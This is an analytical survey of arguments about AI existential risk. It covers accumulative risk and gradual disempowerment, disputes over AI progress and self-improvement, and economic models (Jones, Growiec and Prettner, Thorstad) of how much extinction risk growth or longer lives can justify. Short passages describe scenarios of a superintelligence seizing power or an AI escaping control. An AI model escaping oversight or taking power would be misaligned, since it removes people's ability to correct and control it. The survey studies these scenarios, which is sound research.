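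Harms can also build up through ordinary use. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

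Her main example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost every home. First, AI systems manipulate people by learning which messages influence each person and adjusting them as that person responds, while convincing fakes become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart refrigerators and mirrors, then link them into networks that attack power grids. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. By this time, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them.

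Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. A government that nobody believes will struggle to calm a financial panic, and mass unemployment leaves less tax revenue to repair the power grid. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have withstood spreads from one failing system to the next.

Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability. The last step is the hardest to defend, because societies often recover from collapse, and many people would survive even the loss of global institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including hers, also assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose ground. A society with a failing grid might be unable to keep its data centres running, which would slow the harms from AI.

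*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, a more modest claim that is easier to support. For example, if fake videos make it harder for two governments to trust each other during a nuclear crisis, they raise the danger even if neither society has collapsed.

### Losing influence through useful services

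Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without any breakdown or any AI plotting against them. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Firms supply what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because firms need their work.

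If a firm replaces its accountants with AI and cuts its prices, its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. Students see that accountancy has no future and stop training for it, which leaves firms even more dependent on AI. Each decision is sensible, and customers benefit from lower prices. But if the same thing happens in nearly every occupation, wages become a small part of the economy and households lose most of their spending power. Firms then produce more for those who still have money, including AI systems that manage investments, and less for everyone else.

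Governments depend on people too, for taxes, labour and military service. This has given them practical reasons to educate citizens and to extend political rights. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, and can use AI for administration and defence, has less reason to listen to voters.

Culture could change in similar ways. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from others, so many people may come to rely on them for friendship and advice. AI could also keep harmful beliefs alive. In the past, an ideology that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear with their community, but AI systems could keep spreading it after the community is gone.

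The changes reinforce one another. People might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend those profits to influence policy and public opinion. In the milder version of the outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider either version a huge loss of human potential if it becomes permanent. They add that making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough to prevent this, since the accounting software in the example works exactly as the firm wants.

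Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably on investments or a universal basic income. But people would then depend on governments and companies that no longer needed their work, and might find it hard to defend that income.

The American labour figures from 2026 show no sign that this process has begun. But they do not refute the theory, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse only as AI takes over the last tasks. This makes the theory hard to test early. Labour's share of GDP may be a better indicator than wages, since it has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI took over much of the economy's cognitive work and that share did not fall, the first step of the argument would be wrong.

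*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, from widespread use of AI through job losses to people who cannot meet basic needs. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen downstream, in how society uses AI and supports people who lose their income. Delaying one system gives governments more time for that work, but they still have to do it.

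### Why outcomes could still be sudden

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it does not protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker, unlike a hospital, does not have to reorganise or wait for a regulator before using a new capability. They argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders, and they would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict what companies may release.

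An AI that speeds up its own development could also bypass most of the usual delays, because the company that built it can use it for research without waiting for outside customers. Each improved version could then help build the next. MacAskill's argument for rapid progress starts from how fast AI's cognitive work is growing. Total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as humans, he expects total research effort to grow much faster.

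This is the main disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI overtaking humans at almost every task within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, the AI Futures Project says it expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Its separate reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on the speed of progress.

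They disagree about how much AI needs to learn from being used. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor think each round of progress must wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. If a system needs years of experience in real hospitals to become a good doctor, speeding up laboratory research helps only a little. But a system that became extremely good at programming might acquire general skills that it could apply elsewhere with little feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside its technical design.

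The evidence on self-improvement from 2026 is mixed. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted that the project added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

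Open-ended research has proved harder. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026. In the two case studies behind that essay, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

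Even if AI did only the engineering, it could speed up research a great deal. If engineering takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, researchers can finish projects 2.5 times as fast, but the remaining 40% limits any further gain. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI would also have to choose good questions and judge the answers. Two case studies are weak evidence about what current agents can do, and even weaker evidence about next year's. Narayanan (2026) accordingly says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless past trends break suddenly, for example because of self-improvement.

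Sudden catastrophe could also follow if an AI escaped control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that people could control advanced AI even if its goals differed from theirs, and that this did not seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it deeply wrong to think that control needs no technical breakthroughs. An escaped AI would not need anyone to adopt it, and if it were capable enough, a single failure of control could lead to catastrophe.

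Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Even a small chance that they are wrong greatly changes the expected value. Someone who is 90% confident in their view, but sees a 10% chance of extinction if it is wrong, still puts the overall risk of extinction at 1%. By the earlier arithmetic for people now alive, balancing that risk would take 267 years of the benefits that current users get from chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they consider such probabilities too unreliable to guide policy.

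### Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

If catastrophes can grow out of present harms, people who worry only about sudden extinction may neglect one of its causes. Critics have long said they do. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 people each from the United States and Britain in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then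 rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. "Unclear" means the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
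| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

Only one of the six results for immediate harm points towards distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

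These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They cannot rule out that institutions become distracted, because a few headlines are very different from years of news coverage, and the participants were not allocating budgets or writing laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

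Another version of the complaint is that talk of existential risk creates hype, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

### Counting what an everyday use contributes

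Longtermist arguments may apply even to a slightly better scheduling assistant, which seemed too minor for them. It saves its user a few minutes a week, but if it also leads firms to let software make decisions that staff used to make, it contributes to the long-term effects of that shift.

An AI product's small share of a large risk could outweigh its direct benefit to users. If 1,000 widely used AI products together created a 10% chance of human extinction, and each were equally responsible, each would add 0.01 percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of 32 million life-years for people now alive, more than twice the 12 million QALYs that a year of AI use might bring to 1.2 billion people. These numbers are invented, and real products would not contribute equally.

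The loss would be harder to measure if people survived but no longer had any influence. On the person-affecting view, that might be a fairly small loss as long as everyone stayed healthy and comfortable, but on the impersonal view it might be nearly as bad as extinction.

Withdrawing one of the 1,000 products would remove at most its own share of the risk, and perhaps less if customers switched to a competitor. Rules that apply to all such products would therefore reduce an accumulating risk more than delaying any one of them. If a single superintelligent system poses a decisive risk, however, delaying that system postpones the whole danger.

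Everyday uses can also contribute to good large-scale outcomes. An assistant that saves a nurse ten minutes on a patient's notes brings a small benefit that day. If those notes also help researchers finish a trial sooner, the assistant has helped bring forward a treatment that could save many lives.

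## How much extinction risk higher living standards can justify

AI could raise incomes by 2% or tenfold, so higher living standards can be either an everyday improvement or a large-scale outcome. Comparing them with extinction requires valuing years of life in terms of income, which economists already do when they advise governments on how much to spend on preventing deaths.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) starts from American figures. The life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is valued at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption, or spending on goods and services, is about $40,000 per person a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption.

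For small gains, the highest acceptable extinction risk is roughly the percentage rise in consumption divided by six, so a permanent 2% rise justifies a risk of at most about 0.33%. This is much less than Bostrom's formula gave for a life 2% better, because 2% more consumption makes life only about a third of a percent better. On Jones's exchange rate, making life 5% better would take a permanent rise in consumption of roughly 35% to 45%.

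### Why extra income can reach a ceiling

Valuing large gains in living standards requires a further assumption about how quickly extra income loses value. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives the value of a year of life at each level of consumption. In the standard version, extra income loses value faster when a parameter called γ (gamma) is higher. If someone becomes ten times as rich, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them when γ is 1, a hundredth as much when it is 2, and a thousandth when it is 3.

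Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and let death have a utility of zero. With Jones's exchange rate, the value of a year is

u(c) = 6 + ln c if γ = 1, and u(c) = 6 + (1 − c^(1−γ))/(γ − 1) if γ is greater than 1.

Under the first formula, logarithmic utility, every doubling of income is worth the same, as assumed earlier, so the value of a year has no upper limit. When γ is 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption and can never reach 7. Doubling today's consumption raises the value to 6.5, halfway to the limit, so all later growth, even if it never ended, could add no more than that one doubling did.

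A gamble on higher consumption is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the new utility exceeds today's utility. The next table applies this test to permanent changes in consumption, with life expectancy unchanged. The figures use Jones's exchange rate but are not his own.

| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.32% |
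| Doubling | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Curvature (γ) hardly affects the acceptable extinction risk for a 2% rise in consumption, but it strongly affects the acceptable risk for very large rises. For any γ above 1, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption is 1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)). At a γ of 2, this is about 14%, so someone who accepts that value should refuse a 15% risk of extinction even if everyone would gain limitless wealth.

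### How long Jones's planner would use the AI

Economists often study such choices by imagining a planner who wants the greatest total welfare. In Jones's simplest model, the planner decides how long to use an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here, exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at six and rises as people get richer, and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

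| Curvature | Years of use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5 and the planner never uses the AI, whatever the curvature of the utility function. At 1% risk, a planner with logarithmic utility would use it for 40 years. The result therefore depends heavily on the risk figure, and Jones says both figures are "completely made up".

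His second model avoids this problem by calculating the largest single risk the planner would accept at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes unlimited immediately. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

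| Effect of the AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, unlimited consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%, half the 14.3% in the earlier table. The figure is lower because people who refuse the AI still get 2% richer each year, so they also approach the same ceiling, but more slowly.

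Longer lives justify much more extinction risk than higher incomes do when γ is 2 or 3. By Jones's formula, halving the death rate without speeding up growth would justify a risk of about 26% when γ is 2. Raising growth to 10% as well adds only three percentage points. Jones explains that extinction risk and ordinary mortality are in the same units, since both concern how long people live, whereas extra consumption soon loses most of its value. Bostrom's very high thresholds depend on the same effect, but he assumes lives of 1,400 years rather than Jones's 200.

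Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can make the planner less cautious if the AI lowers death rates. With unlimited consumption and a curvature of 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because there is more future to lose. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the planner counts the longer lives of everyone in every later generation.

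This result, which seems to contradict the longtermist case for caution, depends on what happens to births. In the model, the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. If limited space or resources forced people to have fewer children as they lived longer, the total number of years lived might not rise, which would remove this reason for accepting a greater risk.

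### What the model implies for a one-year delay

Jones assumes that the planner must launch the AI now or never, as in Bostrom's simplest model. He notes that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk. The next paragraph uses his second model to calculate how much safer the AI would have to become during a year's delay for the delay to be worthwhile. These figures are not in his paper.

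Suppose the launch risk is 3% and a successful launch would raise growth to 10%. At a curvature of 2, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.14 percentage points. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold is about 0.6 points, because waiting would mean more deaths as well as lost income. With logarithmic utility, these thresholds rise to about 0.7 and 1.1 points. So if extra income quickly loses its value, even a very large economic boom is a fairly weak reason to refuse a year's delay.

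*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds pauses to Jones's model. Its original results were too unfavourable to pausing in some cases, because a coding error sometimes kept the program from finding the best answer. In the results corrected in August 2025, the planner should sometimes pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the pace of development when people don't know how productive safety research will be.

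### Who gains, and how poor they are

The exchange rate of six years' consumption for a year of life applies to an average American. Under Jones's formula with a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half as much as that, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. For 10% growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the richer one less than 0.8%. A planner using global figures would probably accept more risk than one using American figures.

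But the formula becomes unreliable at low incomes. At a curvature of 2, it gives a negative value to the life of anyone consuming less than about $5,700 a year, implying they would be better off dead. At a curvature of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less and plainly don't regard their lives as worse than death. The calculations are therefore more trustworthy for people who are already comfortable than for those who would gain most from growth.

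Jones also assumes the same rise in consumption for everyone. If everyone started with the same consumption, and AI multiplied it by ten for half of humanity but halved it for the rest, average consumption would be more than five times as high. But at a curvature of 2, the average value of a year of life would fall from 6 to 5.95, so someone who didn't know which half they would be in should refuse the AI even if it carried no risk of extinction.

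*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models this problem for households that cannot insure themselves against losing their share of the economy. In the model, these households may veto AI development that would be efficient if they were insured. Insurance, or a credible promise to share the gains, could therefore make people more willing to accept AI without making the technology safer.

Another assumption is that a failed launch kills everyone. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still find it profitable to keep them alive. If people could flee to a rival system, a superintelligence that took too much from them would drive them away. One without rivals could still gain by letting people prosper and taking a share of what they produced for many years. If it had no long-term interest in them,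 people could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid them in advance. Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires an AI that cares little about the future and that people can neither punish nor escape.

This argument depends on people remaining worth trading with. If machines could produce everything more cheaply and needed the land and energy that people use, people's future output would give them little bargaining power. But if Thompson is right, some failures that Jones counts as extinction would leave people alive but poorer. By Jones's exchange rate, permanently halving consumption is about as bad as a 12% risk of death if utility is logarithmic, or a 17% risk if its curvature is 2.

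### When a planner would refuse transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a transformative AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people takes over the main decisions in the economy. Growth can then rise from 1.75% a year to the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, perhaps 20% to 30%. The AI may share human goals, or it may cause extinction, either immediately or later.

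With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, a planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of about 45% if utility is logarithmic, but only about one in a hundred thousand if its curvature is 2. These results differ from each other far more than Jones's do because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, instead of fitting their utility function to what people pay to avoid death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum.

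The value of a year of life in the last column below was calculated from their formula and that starting level.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Implied value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years' consumption |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | About 430 years' consumption |
| 2 | 0.001% | About 47,000 years' consumption |

At a curvature of 2, people in this model already have 99.998% of the greatest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. The last row also implies that an American consuming $40,000 a year would value a year of life at nearly $2 billion, thousands of times Jones's figure. The one-in-a-hundred-thousand limit therefore reflects the starting assumption more than the choices people make. Jones's limits of about 2% to 7% are a better guide to the risk that growth alone could justify at a curvature of 2 or 3.

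Logarithmic utility also has consequences that few people would accept. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the same planner would prefer about 42 years of 30% growth followed by certain extinction to ordinary growth with no extinction. The planner discounts later years at 3% and gives enormous weight to wealth before extinction. Jones similarly finds it unappealing that someone with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption.

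Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that builds up as the economy grows. If the yearly danger rises without limit as people get richer, a planner whose utility has a curvature well above 1 essentially always prefers that nobody build transformative AI. Even if the danger levels off, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a long-run risk of at most about 1 in 11,000 a year at a curvature of 1.5, or about 1.7% a year with logarithmic utility.

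Growiec and Prettner defend a curvature above 1 because most estimates from people's behaviour are in that range. But that behaviour mostly concerns money, such as how people spread their spending over time, and may not show how humanity should treat a risk to everyone at once. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this, and note that evolution may have made people more averse to a shared danger than to an equal danger that strikes individuals separately.

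They also warn that the decision may fall to the heads of a few AI companies, whose past successes suggest an unusual appetite for risk. Competition could push companies further. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. If the market is large enough, the firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A planner who refused the risk would not stop such a race without rules that changed the firms' incentives.

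### Spending money to lower the risk

People could also keep the growth and use some of it to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade are at least that large.

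If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it, provided the spending works. In Jones's full model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when the model places no value on future generations. He says the right amount is far above current spending (Stanford GSB, 2026).

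One per cent of American GDP is roughly $900 per person. At $10 million a life, spending that much for a year is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 11,000. A delay to AI that reduced GDP by the same amount would have to lower the risk by as much. Americans get $172 billion a year of consumer surplus from chatbots, or about $500 per person, which would justify a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 20,000.

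Growiec and Prettner's spending figures are much higher. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At that growth rate they would be back at today's living standards in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less absurd than it sounds. But neither calculation shows that money can buy this much safety. Jones's case for spending weakens if extra researchers make little progress, though a delay might still help by giving existing researchers more time.

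### Whether faster growth can make people safer

All these comparisons treat life without advanced AI as safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that if a dangerous technology already exists, stopping technological development is not safe, because the world would never gain better defences against it.

They call the danger that lasts longer when progress is slow, as in the "time of perils", state risk, and the danger that comes from inventing something new transition risk. If δ(A) is the yearly state risk at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level, the total state risk is

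X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Doubling the speed at every level halves X.

Growth can also lead people to spend more on safety. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption today but 69 once people are ten times as rich. A richer society should therefore give up more consumption to avoid disaster. Risk may rise at first and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists use for pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period closer. The value of extra income falls sharply, which made Jones's planner reluctant to gamble and also makes this planner willing to pay for safety.

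This requires the acceleration to speed up dangerous and protective technologies alike, and governments not to fail too badly at using new wealth for safety. Growiec and Prettner describe one version of the model in which humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output it consumes falls towards zero fast enough. People could still be well off, since a small share of an enormous economy can be a great deal, but consuming so little of it would take extraordinary restraint.

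Hurrying must not make the inventions themselves much more dangerous. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the yearly danger grows more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, people finish the experiments in half the time but face twice the total risk.

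The safest pace then depends on which danger is larger. Suppose that at the normal pace, state risks add up to 10% and transition risks to 1%, and that doubling the pace halves the first and doubles the second. The safest pace is about three times the normal one, which lowers the total risk from 11% to about 6%. If the two figures are swapped, the safest pace is about a third of the normal one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that some growth is safer than none whenever there is any state risk.

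Their result is a good reason not to treat a permanent halt as risk-free, but a much weaker reason to release a superintelligence quickly, because most of the danger from a launch is transition risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers can add that benefit to Jones's second model. If humanity faced a 0.1% annual chance of extinction without AI and a successful launch removed it, the acceptable launch risk at a curvature of 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 9.6%.

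### Higher incomes compared with longer lives

That benefit matters so much because it lengthens people's lives. The same is true of medical progress, where Jones's results for γ of 2 or 3 agree with Bostrom's. For someone with 40 years left, one extra year justifies a risk of death of about 2.4%, if all years count equally. To justify the same risk, income would have to rise permanently by about 16% to 18%. Ten extra years justify a risk of 20%, while even unlimited consumption justifies only 14.3% when γ is 2.

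## Whether effects on the distant future can be estimated well enough to decide

Counting all future generations supports delay only if people can tell how today's decision will affect humanity over thousands of years. Experts do badly over much shorter periods. The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasts. In that research, experts' accuracy fell until it was only somewhat better than chance about five years out. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts covering more than a century.

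### Effects nobody can foresee

James Lenman and Hilary Greaves, among other philosophers, have written about the difficulty of estimating an action's distant effects, a problem known as cluelessness. Suppose a government delays an AI system by a year. Some people keep jobs they would have lost, so they stay in their city instead of moving and meet different partners. They then have different children, and different descendants, from the ones they would otherwise have had. After a few centuries, almost everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed without the delay, and some of these people might start or prevent terrible wars.

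Effects like these need not influence the decision. If a delay is as likely to lead to the birth of a tyrant as to prevent it, the two possibilities cancel out in expected value. The decision is harder when there are specific reasons on both sides. A delay gives safety researchers more time, but it may also let a less careful developer catch up. Nobody knows exactly how to weigh these effects, but that doesn't make them equal, and a small change in the weights can determine whether the delay does more good than harm.

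Extinction is easier to reason about than most distant effects, because humanity would not come back. People still have to estimate whether a delay makes extinction less likely and how much would be lost if it happened. Most of the mathematical work is about the second estimate.

### How quickly influence fades

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce roughly 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Work on preventing extinction would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, when he takes the far future to begin. He then asks how long that difference would last.

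Two kinds of event could erase the difference the donor's money made. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the money had helped save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, that chance is 37% for 10,000 years and less than 0.005% for 100,000.

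The expected value of the extinction work is

EV = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral runs from a thousand years from now until the last stars burn out.

| Part | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the chance that civilisation exists in a thousand years | 2 in 100 trillion |
| vₑ | Value of a year of civilisation on Earth | 6 billion QALYs |
| vₛ | Value of a year of civilisation around one settled star | 300 million QALYs |
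| n(t) | Number of stars settled by time t | Settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light |
| r | Yearly rate of events that erase the difference | Left open |

To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they could raise its probability by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work. He chose this value and most of the others to be unfavourable to longtermism.

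The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, while the chance that the money still matters shrinks exponentially, so the second effect eventually outweighs the first. With these values, extinction work does more good than public health if r is below 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400 a year. If humanity never leaves Earth, r must be below about 1 in 83 million a year. That is a very demanding condition, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone be higher. Under less cautious assumptions, in which $1 million lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10 billion and civilisation on Earth becomes 100 times as valuable as it is now, r only has to be below 0.6% a year.

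These thresholds apply to a donor with $1 million, and a decision about superintelligence could change humanity's chances by far more. Suppose a year's delay raises the chance that civilisation exists in a thousand years by 0.1 percentage points. Using Tarsney's figure for Earth, the expected gain is 6 million QALYs for every year the difference lasts. The delay in the earlier example lost 89 million years of life, counting heart disease deaths and the hours people would have saved, so the difference would need to last only about 15 years to make up for that loss.

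### If the danger never ends

People who think extinction is likely usually think that preventing it is extremely important. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and so on. These chances add up to an expected future of only four centuries. With a constant risk r per century, the expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries.

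Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% a century, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, without changing later risks. In Thorstad's model, this is worth ten years of human existence. If the risk is 2% a century instead, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is also worth ten years, because the cut is a tenth as likely to prevent extinction but the expected future it protects is ten times as long. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth 5 years when the risk is 20% a century, and 50 years when it is 2%.

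Growth in the value of future centuries adds less to the value of reducing risk if the risk is high, as the pessimist believes. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, but nearly 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. Without growth, even cutting the risk by 90% in every future century, starting from 20%, would be worth only 45 times as much as the present century.

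This model can be applied to a one-year delay of superintelligence, though the figures below are not Thorstad's. They assume a constant population of 8.3 billion, 62 million deaths during the year, and a launch that would otherwise very probably succeed and let people live 1,400 years on average, as Bostrom expects. A later extinction would also cut those long lives short, so a higher risk after the launch reduces both the harm and the benefit of the delay.

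| Extinction risk per century after launch | Expected future | Life-years lost by a year's delay | Launch risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 21 billion | 0.63 percentage points |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 76 billion | 0.09 points |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 86 billion | 0.01 points |

If only people now alive count, the delay must remove about 0.75 percentage points of risk in every row to be justified, because 62 million deaths are about 0.75% of the population. Counting all future generations therefore makes little difference in the top row. With a billion-year future, a far smaller reduction of one part in a billion justified a year's delay.

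The hours that everyday improvements would have saved a billion people in a year add up to only 5.9 million years of life. Even in the top row, removing 1 part in 560,000 of extinction risk makes up for losing them. Thorstad's argument therefore hardly affects the case for ranking survival above convenience, but it greatly weakens the longtermist reply to someone who wants to end ageing soon.

### Whether the dangerous period will pass

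The usual reply is that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the "time of perils". *High risk, low reward* also models this case. The table gives the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
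| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

So the reply has to assume that the danger will end soon and that the risk after that will be very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

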